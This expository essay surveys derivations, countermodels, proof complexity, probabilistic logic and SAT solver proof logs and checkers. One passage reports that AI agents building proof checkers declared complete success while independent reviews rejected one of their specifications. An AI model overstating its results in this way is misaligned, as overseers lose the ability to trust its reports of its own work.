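A simple example is the following argument: all humans are mortal and all Greeks are human, so all Greeks are mortal. It mentions three properties and no relations between things, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of thing, depending on which of the properties a thing has. Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that for statements of this type it is enough to consider models up to a certain size. Here, only which of the eight kinds exist matters. At least one must, which leaves 2⁸ − 1 = 255 cases. The premises exclude humans who are not mortal and Greeks who are not human,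 so only four kinds and 15 cases remain. All Greeks are mortal in each of the 15, so a program that checks them can answer "yes" without giving the two-step derivation that any Greek is human and therefore mortal.

In 1955 Evert Beth described a way to get the derivation from the search itself. His method, the tableau, looks for a countermodel by assuming that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and breaking these statements into simpler ones. Suppose that every guest came by train or by bus, that nobody came by bus, and that Anne is a guest. To test whether Anne came by train, we assume that she didn't. For Anne, the first premise can be true in three ways, so the search splits into three branches.

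- Anne is not a guest, which contradicts the third premise.
- Anne came by train, which contradicts the assumption.
- Anne came by bus, which contradicts the second premise.

Every branch ends in a contradiction, so there is no countermodel. The branches also give us an argument by cases. Anne is a guest, so she came by train or by bus. She didn't come by bus, so she came by train.

Beth's method finds a derivation for every first-order entailment. If a systematic search never finishes, at least one branch goes on for ever without a contradiction, and that branch describes a countermodel, possibly one with infinitely many objects. So when there is no countermodel, every branch closes after finitely many steps, and the finished tableau contains a derivation. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may run for ever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always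 tell whether a first-order conclusion follows.

Recent work on other logics has filled the same kind of gap. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) studies logics about what agents "see to it that" happens and what they ought to do. Researchers already knew that a program can decide which statements are valid in these logics, because every invalid statement has a finite countermodel. The paper's main logic of obligation also had a complete set of axioms already, so the derivations existed, but the decision method didn't construct them. The new algorithm applies the rules backwards from the statement, returning a derivation if it succeeds and a countermodel if it fails. It checks for loops because the search might otherwise never end. It can be used to check whether an agent's choice complies with its obligations. Lyon and van Berkel regard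 both the derivations and the countermodels as explanations.

### Logics that no set of rules completes

First-order logic can make statements about all objects, and second-order logic can also make statements about all properties of objects. Second-order logic can therefore express mathematical induction in a single axiom: if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every natural number has it. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that axioms of this kind describe the natural numbers completely, in that all their models have the same structure. A statement of arithmetic is therefore true exactly when the second-order axioms entail it.

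Second-order logic has no sound and complete rules that a program can apply. Suppose it had.

1. A program could then list every derivation from the axioms of arithmetic.
2. For any statement of arithmetic, either the statement or its denial is true, so the axioms entail one of them, and its derivation would eventually appear on the list.
3. The program could therefore settle every question in arithmetic.
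4. Some of these questions amount to asking whether a given computer program ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can answer all questions of that kind.

The argument holds only for rules that a program can apply. Without this condition, we could make every second-order truth an axiom and call the system complete, but nobody would be able to tell which statements were axioms.

Any particular entailment can still be proved. If one system of rules can't derive it, a stronger system can, and mathematicians often prove second-order results in set theory. But there will be other entailments that the stronger system can't derive.

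Restricting attention to finite structures causes a similar problem, even in first-order logic. Databases and chip designs are finite, so someone who works with them may want to know what is true in every finite structure. If each person in a finite group gives one present to a member of the group, and nobody receives more than one, then everyone receives a present, because there are as many presents as people. In an infinite group, the first person could give to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and the first would receive nothing. Because of this countermodel, first-order logic contains no derivation of the conclusion that everyone receives a present.

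Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no rules we add can be sound for finite structures and also derive everything that is true in all of them. For any computer program, we can write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of its run, from start to stop. The statement is true in some finite structure if the program stops, and in none if it runs forever. If the program runs forever, the negation of the statement is true in all finite structures, so complete rules would derive it. We could then run the program while also searching for this derivation. Either the program would stop or we would find the derivation, so we could always determine whether a program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do.

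For finite structures, a program that checks them in order of size will find any countermodel that exists, but no set of rules derives all the truths. The reverse is true in ordinary first-order logic, where a program can find every derivation but not every countermodel.

### Truth in a single structure

Many everyday questions are about one particular structure. Suppose a company's database lists its 100 employees and records which of them have completed safety training. A program checks whether everyone has by reading the table, and it returns "yes". It hasn't derived this answer from any general statement about the company, and the company may not have written one down.

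Halpern and Vardi (1991), in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, argue that this can be a better way to represent knowledge in general. A program can store a structure and check whether a statement is true in it, instead of storing what an agent knows as a collection of statements and looking for proofs. The structure can also represent ignorance by including every situation the agent can't rule out. In the cave game from the beginning, it would contain the three arrangements of pits that fit the explorer's observations. The explorer knows the square above the start is safe because it is safe in all three.

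Checking one structure is also much easier than establishing entailment. In propositional logic, we can evaluate a statement under a single assignment in time proportional to the statement's length, but no known method for testing entailment runs in polynomial time in every case. In first-order logic, a check in a finite structure always ends, but no program can decide every question of entailment. Lyon and van Berkel point to the same difference in logics of obligation. An earlier algorithm by Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas checks whether an obligation holds in a given model, while Lyon and van Berkel's determines whether a statement holds in every model.

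Raymond Reiter showed in 1984 that we can turn a finite database into a set of first-order premises. The records alone are not enough, because they don't rule out unrecorded employees or training. Reiter's method adds three kinds of axiom.

- Everyone is one of the 100 people listed.
- Different names refer to different people.
- Nobody has completed the training except those whom the database records as having done so.

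With these axioms, the premises entail every first-order statement that is true in the database, so by Gödel's completeness theorem each of those statements has a derivation.

For the company, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 axioms about names, one for each pair of people. To derive that everyone has completed the training, we take an arbitrary employee, use the first axiom to split the argument into 100 cases, and look up the record in each. If only 60 people had completed it and Carla was not one of them, we would need 60 of the axioms about names to derive that she had not completed it, since we have to confirm that she is not Anne, not Ben and so on.

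Reiter's method therefore provides a derivation, but it consists of the same lookups as the program's check, much like the proof that counts every 7 between 1 and 99,999. The reader lacks an informative premise more than a derivation. If the company never lets anyone start work without the training, for example, that rule gives a short derivation that also explains why everyone has completed it. A program can't recover the rule from the records, because they would look the same if all 100 people had happened to take a voluntary course.

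The method also requires a finite structure. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, some truths about those numbers cannot be derived from the axioms.

Engineers who verify chips and software face a similar choice. Pnueli contrasts programs that examine the states of one design, either one at a time or in large sets described by formulas, with deductive systems such as PVS and HOL. With a deductive system, an engineer can prove a property from general premises about the design, but someone has to find those premises first.

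### Derivations that are too long

For a group of fixed size, the conclusion about presents does have a derivation, even in propositional logic. If someone receives nothing, all the presents must go to the others, so there are more presents than people to receive them. Logicians usually express this by saying that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

To write the pigeonhole problem in propositional logic, we use one atom for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. The premises are that every pigeon is in some hole and that no two pigeons share one. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 110 atoms. Giving each pigeon a hole takes 11 statements, and keeping every pair of pigeons from sharing any hole takes 10 × 55 = 550, for a total of 561. A person can see immediately, by counting, that these statements cannot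 all be true.

A resolution prover, which combines statements until it reaches a contradiction, has no rule for counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of statements in its shortest possible proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n. He considered arrangements that nearly work, in which one pigeon has no hole and each of the others has one to itself. For 11 pigeons, there are 11 × 10! = 39,916,800 of them. He linked each arrangement to a long statement in the proof and showed that any one long statement can be linked to only a tiny fraction of the arrangements, so the number of long statements must grow exponentially with n.

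Stephen Cook had already found a much shorter proof in 1976, for a prover that can also introduce definitions. Suppose each of the 11 pigeons had its own hole. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the last pigeon left. The remaining 10 pigeons then have their own holes among nine. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons with separate holes when only one hole remains, which is impossible. The proof defines new atoms for the arrangement in each round, and its total length grows only as a power of n. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) describes the pigeonhole principle as elementary by counting but exponentially hard for weak systems.

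So a derivation may be too long under one set of rules and short under another. In the 1970s, Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether any set of rules gives short proofs of every propositional tautology, a formula that is true under all assignments. *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) recounts that they defined a proof system broadly, as a program that takes a formula and a proposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof in time at most polynomial in the length of both. The program must accept at least one proof of every tautology and no proof of any other formula. Even a completed truth table counts as a proof under this definition, though usually a very long one.

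Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with short proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are equal. A proof is short if its length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the formula. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Whether some assignment makes a formula true is in NP, because that assignment is a certificate. Whether a formula is a tautology is in coNP, because an assignment that makes it false is a certificate that it isn't one.

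The proof of the equivalence is brief. If some proof system has a short proof of every tautology, those proofs are certificates for "yes", so the tautology problem is in NP as well as coNP. Every problem in coNP can be translated into the tautology problem, so NP equals coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and a program that checks these certificates is a proof system.

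Most researchers expect the classes to differ. If they do, every possible proof system has tautologies whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. These proofs exist, but for large formulas they are too long for anyone to write down.

### What is known in 2026

The question was still open at the beginning of December 2026. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that there are no good approaches to P versus NP, and doubted that anyone alive today, "man or machine", would settle it soon. A proof that NP equals coNP would not settle P versus NP, so his doubt does not cover that possibility, but Go Check Yourself's page, dated 5 December, still lists the problem of Cook and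 Reckhow as open.

Two AI results from autumn 2026 are closely related to this subject. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values to n atoms satisfies a list of conditions with three atoms each. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The same bound holds for conditions of any other fixed length.

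If the conditions can't be satisfied, a record of the algorithm's run counts as a proof of this in Cook and Reckhow's sense, because another program can check it by repeating the run. The upper bound on the record's length is now less than exponential in n but still far more than polynomial, and the record need not resemble a derivation.

In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ. These are counterparts of P and NP for computations that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts had thought this step had to come before resolving P versus NP. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that ordinary programs may be much more powerful than these computations, so the result doesn't separate P from NP, let alone NP from coNP.

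Researchers have tried to prove that particular proof systems need long proofs, which *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) describes as the goal of the field. They have proved exponential lower bounds on proof length for resolution and for systems that limit how deeply "and" and "or" can be nested. Nobody has a comparable result for nesting-limited systems that can also count remainders, for example to tell whether the number of true statements in a list is even. *Prove any superpolynomial lower bound for AC0[p]-Frege* notes that the corresponding problem about circuits was solved in 1987. Nobody knows, either, whether there is a best proof system, one whose proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other. *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) calls this one of the main open questions in the subject.

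Even when a short proof exists, a program may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved this for resolution in 2019, assuming that P and NP differ, as *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes. A program can construct from any formula F a second formula that encodes the claim "F has a resolution refutation (a derivation of a contradiction) of length s". If F can be satisfied, the second formula is false under every assignment and has a short refutation, which can be built from an assignment that satisfies F. If F can't be satisfied, any refutation of the second formula is exponentially long, or there is none. A program that always found short refutations quickly could therefore tell whether F can be satisfied by searching for a refutation of the second formula and giving up after a certain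 time. This would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The same method doesn't carry over directly to stronger systems. It needs a program that takes a proof of the statement "F has no short refutation" and determines whether the statement is true for the trivial reason that F can be satisfied. Arteche and colleagues show that this task is NP-hard for systems with a fixed depth of nesting, if translating between problems is allowed to take slightly more than polynomial time. Proving that short proofs in those systems are hard to find will therefore need other ideas, or at least different formulas.

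### When the answer is a quantity

Some programs answer with a probability. Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, attaches a weight to each rule. A situation that breaks a rule is less likely than it would otherwise be, but still possible. If a rule i has weight wᵢ and nᵢ of its instances are true in a situation ω, the probability of the situation is

P(ω) = e^(Σ wᵢnᵢ(ω)) / Z,

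where Z is the sum of the numerators over all situations, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there is one person, Anna, and one rule, "smoking implies cancer", with an illustrative weight of 1.5. There are four possible situations.

| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | Rule true? | Weight of situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | no | no | e^0 = 1 | 0.07 |
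| no | yes | yes | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
| no | no | yes | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |

If we learn that Anna smokes, only the top two rows remain. The probability that she has cancer is the weight of the row with cancer divided by the total weight of both rows, e^1.5/(e^1.5 + 1) ≈ 0.82. If we learn that she doesn't smoke, the other two rows remain. They have equal weights because the rule doesn't distinguish between them, so the probability is 0.5.

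"Anna has cancer" cannot be derived here, since a smoker without cancer remains possible. We can derive the number, in the sense that we can write out the arithmetic and check each line. But the arithmetic adds up situations, and no line goes from Anna's smoking to her cancer.

The number can also change when we add a rule, whereas a conclusion in ordinary logic still follows when we add premises. Suppose we add the rule "Anna does not have cancer" with weight 2, because cancer is rare. The weight of the situation in which Anna smokes and has cancer is still e^1.5, but the weight of the one in which she smokes and is healthy rises to e². The probability of cancer for a smoker falls from 0.82 to e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e²) ≈ 0.38, even though the rule about smoking and its weight haven't changed. We therefore can't treat 0.82 as the strength of a step we could reuse in a longer argument.

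As a weight grows, the rule acts more like an ordinary premise. With only the smoking rule, a weight of 3 gives a smoker a probability of cancer of about 0.95, and a weight of 5 gives more than 0.99. In the limit, as Marra and colleagues point out, the rule becomes a purely logical constraint, and Anna's cancer can then be derived from her smoking by modus ponens.

The sums soon become too large to write out. Marra and colleagues give an example with rules about smoking, stress and who influences whom. For two people there are eight atoms (two for smoking, two for stress and four for influence), so there are 2⁸ = 256 situations. For 100 people there are 10,200 atoms, and the number of situations has more than 3,000 digits. Programs have to use shortcuts or estimate the probability from a sample of situations.

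ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, keeps the proofs. It attaches probabilities to facts, which it treats as independent, and derives everything else by ordinary if-then rules. In Marra and colleagues' version of the alarm example, the probability of a burglary is 0.1, of an earthquake 0.05, and of Mary hearing the alarm 0.3. The query "Mary calls" has two proofs, one from the burglary and one from the earthquake. The probability that all the facts in the burglary proof are true is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and for the earthquake proof it is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.

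Adding the two proofs' probabilities, 0.03 and 0.015, would count the situations with both a burglary and an earthquake twice. The probability that both happen and Mary hears the alarm is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015, so the probability that Mary calls is 0.03 + 0.015 − 0.0015 = 0.0435. The proofs show the different ways Mary might come to call, but the final probability again depends on which situations they share. Marra and colleagues classify DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog with neural networks, as both proof-based and model-based.

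The probabilities also tell us something that the proofs alone did not. When the burglary and the earthquake were both certain facts, there was no way to choose between the two proofs. Now, if Mary calls, the probability that there was a burglary is 0.03/0.0435 ≈ 0.69, and the probability that there was an earthquake is 0.015/0.0435 ≈ 0.34. (They add up to more than 1 because both may have happened.)

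ProbLog and Markov logic also treat missing proofs differently. We could write the smoking rule in ProbLog so that smoking leads to cancer with probability 0.82. A smoker would then have the same probability of cancer as in Markov logic, but it would come from a proof that starts with smoking. A non-smoker would have a probability of 0, instead of the 0.5 in Markov logic, because ProbLog treats whatever it can't derive as false and this program has no proof of cancer without smoking.

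## What record can a solver that works by search give of its answer?

A program that searches for a countermodel and finds none can keep a log of its search, and in modern solvers this log is a proof. The usual solvers for propositional logic are SAT (satisfiability) solvers. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, we give the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The conclusion follows if no assignment of truth values makes them all true.

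If there is a satisfying assignment, the solver prints it and anyone can check it quickly. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing so easy to check. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, recall that developers used to find bugs in their solvers long after release because the programs printed so little with this answer. Solvers in the main track of the field's annual competition have had to produce proofs since 2016, and wrong answers there are now rare.

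### Learning from conflicts

A solver works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is an atom or the negation of an atom. The empty clause has no alternatives, so it can't be true and marks a contradiction. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses these four clauses as an example.

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause excludes one of the four possible assignments, so none is left. Most modern solvers would find this out by conflict-driven clause learning, which might go as follows.

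- The solver guesses that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but this makes clause 2 false.
- The solver traces the conflict back to its guess and adds a new clause, "x", as clause 5.
- Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and this makes clause 4 false. The solver has made no guess that it could take back, so it adds the empty clause and stops.

If all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true. Filling in the values that clauses force in this way is called unit propagation.

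Learning saves more work in larger problems. *The Science of Brute Force* asks whether we can colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red and blue so that no sum a + b = c, with a smaller than b, has all three numbers in one colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6, and 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three of those numbers are now red. The solver can add the clause "1 is red or 3 is red", which excludes 128 of the 2⁹ = 512 colourings at once. With well-chosen guesses, six cases are enough to show that no colouring works.

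The log is the list of learned clauses, in order. In the four-clause example, it contains "x" and then the empty clause. Each follows from the clauses before it, so the log is a derivation of a contradiction. A solver of this kind is therefore both model-based and proof-based, because it searches for a model and draws an inference from every dead end. The log is fairly faithful, since it lists what the solver learned, but it leaves out the guesses and the reasoning behind each clause.

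### Checking the log

A checker can fill in the missing reasoning by unit propagation. For each clause in the log, it assumes that the clause is false and works out which values this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones. To check "x", it assumes that x is false, gets y from clause 1, and finds clause 2 false. The empty clause gives it nothing to assume, so it starts from clause 5.

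With a plain log, the checker has to search for the clauses that force something. The LRAT format avoids the search by naming them. In LRAT, the log of the example amounts to "5: x, by 1 and 2" and "6: empty, by 5, 3 and 4". *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) reports that checking a log without such hints typically took about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking one with hints took almost no time by comparison. Solvers long left the hints out because some are awkward to compute. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes LRAT checking as faster than solving with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

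Many of the clauses in a log contribute nothing to the final contradiction, because the solver cannot determine in advance which ones will be useful. Another program can remove the unneeded clauses by working backwards from the empty clause and keeping only those that later steps use.

### Steps that do not follow from the premises

The standard format for these logs, DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology), also allows steps that the premises do not entail. A solver only needs to show that there is no satisfying assignment, so a step may exclude some satisfying assignments as long as it never excludes the last one. If the enlarged set of clauses is contradictory, the original set must have been too.

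Suppose we keep only clauses 1 and 3, "x or y" and "not x or y". Both are true when y is true and x is false, so the clause "x" doesn't follow from them. DRAT still lets us add it, because if the two clauses have any satisfying assignment, they have one in which x is true. If an assignment satisfies both clauses and makes x false, clause 1 requires y to be true. Switching x to true could only make clause 3 false, since it contains "not x", but clause 3 stays true because y is true.

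The general rule works the same way. To add a clause C that contains x, the checker looks at every clause D that contains "not x". For each one, it joins C to the rest of D and checks by unit propagation that this longer clause follows. If it does, then whenever C is false, the rest of D is true, so switching x to true leaves D true.

Whether the checker allows such a step can depend on which clauses are absent. If we had kept clause 4, "not x or not y", switching x to true would have made that clause false, and the checker would have rejected the step. This is one reason DRAT logs record deletions. Deleting a clause is always safe in a proof of unsatisfiability, since it can't turn a satisfiable set into a contradictory one.

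Mathematicians reason in a similar way when they write "without loss of generality". The Pythagorean triples problem asks whether we can divide the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². A division that works still works if we swap the two parts. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) therefore assumes that 2520 is in the first part, although the problem does not entail this. DRAT also lets a proof define new atoms, as Cook's short proof of the pigeonhole principle does.

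These steps make the log harder to use as an explanation. A reader can stop at any line of an ordinary derivation and take it as entailed by the premises. In a DRAT log, only the final verdict is certain to be correct, and a clause halfway through may be false in some of the premises' models, if they have any.

### Proofs too large to read

Real logs are also too long for anyone to read. *SATViz* (Holzenkamp, Kuryshev and colleagues, 2022) reports that the problems in the 2021 competition had 2.3 million clauses on average, and that the solver Kissat learned an average of 8,676 more per second. At that rate, an hour's run would add about 31 million.

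The Pythagorean triples proof is much larger, at almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues showed that a suitable division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A computer can check the division for 7,824 in a second. To show that there is none for 7,825, they split the problem into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones, which took 800 processor cores about two days. They published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which others can rebuild the proof.

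Another problem is to find the largest n such that, with a given number of colours, we can colour the numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c. Here a and b may be equal. With two colours, the answer is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours, the answer is 160. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2018) established this with a proof of more than two petabytes. Finding the proof took over 14 years of processor time, and checking it with a program that had itself been proved correct took about 36.

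The mathematician Timothy Gowers called the Pythagorean triples result "the most disgusting proof ever", according to Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025). Heule replies there that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. No mathematician understands all of mathematics, so everyone builds on results that others have checked, and a program checks more reliably than a person. This is a good defence of such proofs as grounds for belief, but in making it he concedes that they don't explain. In an article carried by UT Austin, Heule's co-author Oliver Kullmann says the proof gives no underlying reason why the division is impossible.

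A conclusion can have a short explanation even when the solver's log is huge. Dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, because both corners have the same colour and every domino covers one white square and one black one. For a 20 by 20 board, Kissat's proof of this fact has more than 65 million clauses.

Bryant and colleagues blame part of the length on the flat structure of solver proofs, which repeat the same pattern of reasoning for different variables. In November 2026 they extended DRAT with lemmas that a proof can state once and apply many times. A program then translates the result into ordinary DRAT, still proving each lemma only once. They also used a more compact argument for the chessboard, keeping a running count of the colour imbalance from column to column. With lemmas, the proofs for large boards became smaller than the list of clauses that states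 the problem. But the researchers, not the solver, supplied the argument and the lemmas.

Sometimes the speed of a search is more informative than its log. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025) used a solver to repeat a 2010 search for certain pairs of ten-by-ten number grids. The solver excluded one of the five possible cases in about two seconds, which had taken the earlier program 23 days. The log was only about 4 megabytes, but it gave them no mathematical insight. The speed, however, made them suspect that a simple counting argument would exclude the case, and they found one.

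### Checkers written by AI agents

If people can't read a proof, their confidence in it depends on the checker. In November 2026, Philipp, of the German security company secunet, reported on checkers built by AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5. For most log formats, the agents wrote a slower checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in the programming language Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee. Nobody reviewed the code or the proofs that the code meets the specifications, but other programs verified those proofs.

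The fast LRAT checker accepted all 206 logs in a test collection, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. It was as fast as the best unverified checker on one processor thread and took 0.38 times as long on eight. The agents also extended z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as propositional logic, to print certificates. The new checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers z3 gave while verifying 20 pieces of software. The software consisted of Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the success rate on other software may be lower.

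Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed errors in three older checkers. One of them, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8 because it treats a leading zero as a sign of base eight, as some programming languages do. It can therefore accept a proof that two compatible clauses contradict each other. Four solvers, including z3, sometimes answered "unsatisfiable" when there was a solution. A fifth, Sundance, ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem.

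Sundance's error shows that a correct log is not enough. Someone must also check that the clauses express the intended question, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis. The agents' own tests did not reliably catch such errors. One of their specifications failed four of its six independent reviews, although their software had reported complete success each time. Philipp adds that all the agents used models from one family, so they may miss the same errors.

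### What a model checker can give for a "yes"

A model checker is a program that determines whether a design, such as a chip, can ever reach a bad state. If it can, the model checker usually returns a sequence of steps that leads there. If it can't, many model checkers can return an inductive invariant, which is a statement about the design's state that meets three conditions:

- It is true in every starting state.
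- If it is true in one state, it is true in every state that the design can reach from there in one step.
- It is false in every bad state.

The first two conditions guarantee that the statement stays true however long the design runs, and the third then guarantees that the design never reaches a bad state.

Suppose a counter in a chip can hold the numbers from 0 to 7. It starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each tick, and wraps around after 7, so 6 leads to 0. The chip fails if the counter ever reaches 7. "The counter is not 7" is true at the start and false in the bad state, but it doesn't meet the second condition because it doesn't exclude 5, which the counter never reaches but which would lead to 7. "The counter is even" meets all three conditions because 0 is even, each tick takes an even number to another even number, and 7 is odd.

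A SAT solver can check each condition by searching for an exception, such as an even number that leads to an odd one. If it finds none, its log is a proof that the condition holds. An invariant turns a question about runs of any length into three questions about single states and single steps.

The invariant can also be much shorter than a list of states. If the counter had 64 binary digits instead of three, it would go through 2⁶³ values, more than nine quintillion, but "the counter is even" would still be enough. This invariant also seems to be the real reason the counter never reaches 7, although the argument is by induction, and Lange doubts that inductive arguments explain.

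Other invariants explain much less. If a design is safe, the statement that it is in one of its reachable states is always an inductive invariant, but writing that out may take an enormous list. IC3, a widely used method that Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, looks for a shorter invariant by learning clauses. In the example, it could find that 5 leads to 7 and look for a general clause that excludes 5. The clause "the last binary digit is 0" would be enough, and it happens to mean that the counter is even. For a real chip, the result may be thousands of clauses about individual digits, with no such simple meaning.

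### Making solver answers readable

SATViz draws what a solver is doing. It represents each variable as a point and links variables that occur in the same clause. As the solver runs, SATViz highlights the variables in recently learned clauses. In one problem with 94,663 variables, the highlighted area moved across the picture like a windscreen wiper. Drawing more than about 50,000 variables took over a minute, so SATViz can merge neighbouring points. The pictures show where in the problem the solver is working, but not what it has inferred.

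Another approach is to look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a contradictory set of constraints that stops being contradictory if we remove any one of them. It does for a contradiction what a justification does for a conclusion, but it can still be very large. Heule (2018), in *Brute trust*, describes using proof checkers to shrink a network of points that can't be coloured with four colours if linked points must have different colours. The links join points exactly one unit apart, so the network shows that colouring the whole plane under the same rule takes at least five colours. Keeping only what the proof needed reduced the network to 553 points. Heule calls this a step towards understanding, but admits that 553 points are still hard for people to comprehend.

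Small subsets are more useful in puzzles. To explain why a sudoku cell must contain a 4, a program can assume that it doesn't and look for a few rules and filled-in cells that contradict this assumption. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) tests the hypothesis that such subsets closely match the way people solve many kinds of puzzle. Existing programs didn't find good enough subsets, so the researchers developed a randomised search.

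A longer explanation can link many such steps, each of which adds a simple fact. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* starts from the proofs that z3 prints because they are more readable, though longer, than the compact formats made for checkers. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* instead converts a solver's log into an explanation in several stages. Its method removes statements about variables that the user never saw, replaces the solver's internal constraints with the user's own, and drops unused steps. It then keeps only the steps that narrow down the value of a single variable, and can look for a smaller set of reasons for each one.

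The researchers tested this on sudokus with no solution, scheduling problems with too little time, and programs with a deliberate mistake. Even the slowest version was at least ten times faster than the best earlier method, which builds the explanation one step at a time without a log. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 faulty programs, but its explanations for the 100 sudokus were simpler.

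| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of constraints in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Log, unused steps removed | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Log, with fewer of the recorded reasons | 82.0 | 4.2 |
| Log, with reasons chosen from all constraints | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| Earlier method, without a log | 37.2 | 1.2 |

The best new explanations are also less faithful to the search. When the program chooses reasons from all the constraints, it may replace the ones the solver used. The explanation is correct and easier to follow, but an engineer couldn't rely on it to find out how the solver reached its answer. The study counted steps and constraints, which doesn't show how well people understand the explanations.

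Removing the solver's extra variables may also discard something useful, because a new variable can stand for an idea that shortens the whole argument, much as a definition does in mathematics. The researchers leave open how a program could present such variables to a user who has never seen them.

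## What can a model explain that a derivation cannot?

Derivations, justifications and solver logs all explain conclusions that follow from the premises. People who write ontologies often need to know why the reasoner didn't report a conclusion they expected, and in that case they have no derivation to look at. A failed search for a derivation shows little by itself, since the program may have stopped too early or lacked a rule it needed. A single countermodel proves that the conclusion doesn't follow, because it makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

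One example from Borgwardt and colleagues concerns pizza Margherita. Suppose an ontology contains three statements.

1. Every Margherita has a tomato topping and a mozzarella topping.
2. Tomato and mozzarella are vegetarian.
3. A pizza is vegetarian if and only if all its toppings are vegetarian.

It doesn't follow that every Margherita is vegetarian. A Margherita could have tomato, mozzarella and ham. It would have both toppings that statement 1 requires, and nothing in the ontology rules out a third. All three statements would be true, but the pizza wouldn't be vegetarian.

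We also have to state in the ontology that the list of toppings is complete. If we add "a Margherita has no toppings except tomato and mozzarella", the pizza with ham is no longer a countermodel, and we can derive the conclusion. Every topping of a Margherita must then be tomato or mozzarella, which are both vegetarian, so the pizza is vegetarian. People usually assume a list of ingredients is complete without being told. The countermodel with ham reveals this unstated assumption, which a list of the stated premises would not.

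### Showing only the relevant part

The countermodel with ham is small because the ontology is small, but a countermodel for a medical ontology may contain thousands of objects. *Counter Model Transformation for Explaining Non-Subsumption in EL* (Alrabbaa, Hieke and Turhan, 2021) shows how to reduce the size of such a countermodel.

One approach starts from the canonical model, which many reasoners for the logic EL build anyway. It contains one object for each concept in the ontology, with only the properties that the ontology requires. The ontology entails that every A is a B exactly when this is true in the canonical model. The model is therefore a countermodel to every conclusion of this form that doesn't follow, but it covers the whole vocabulary of the ontology.

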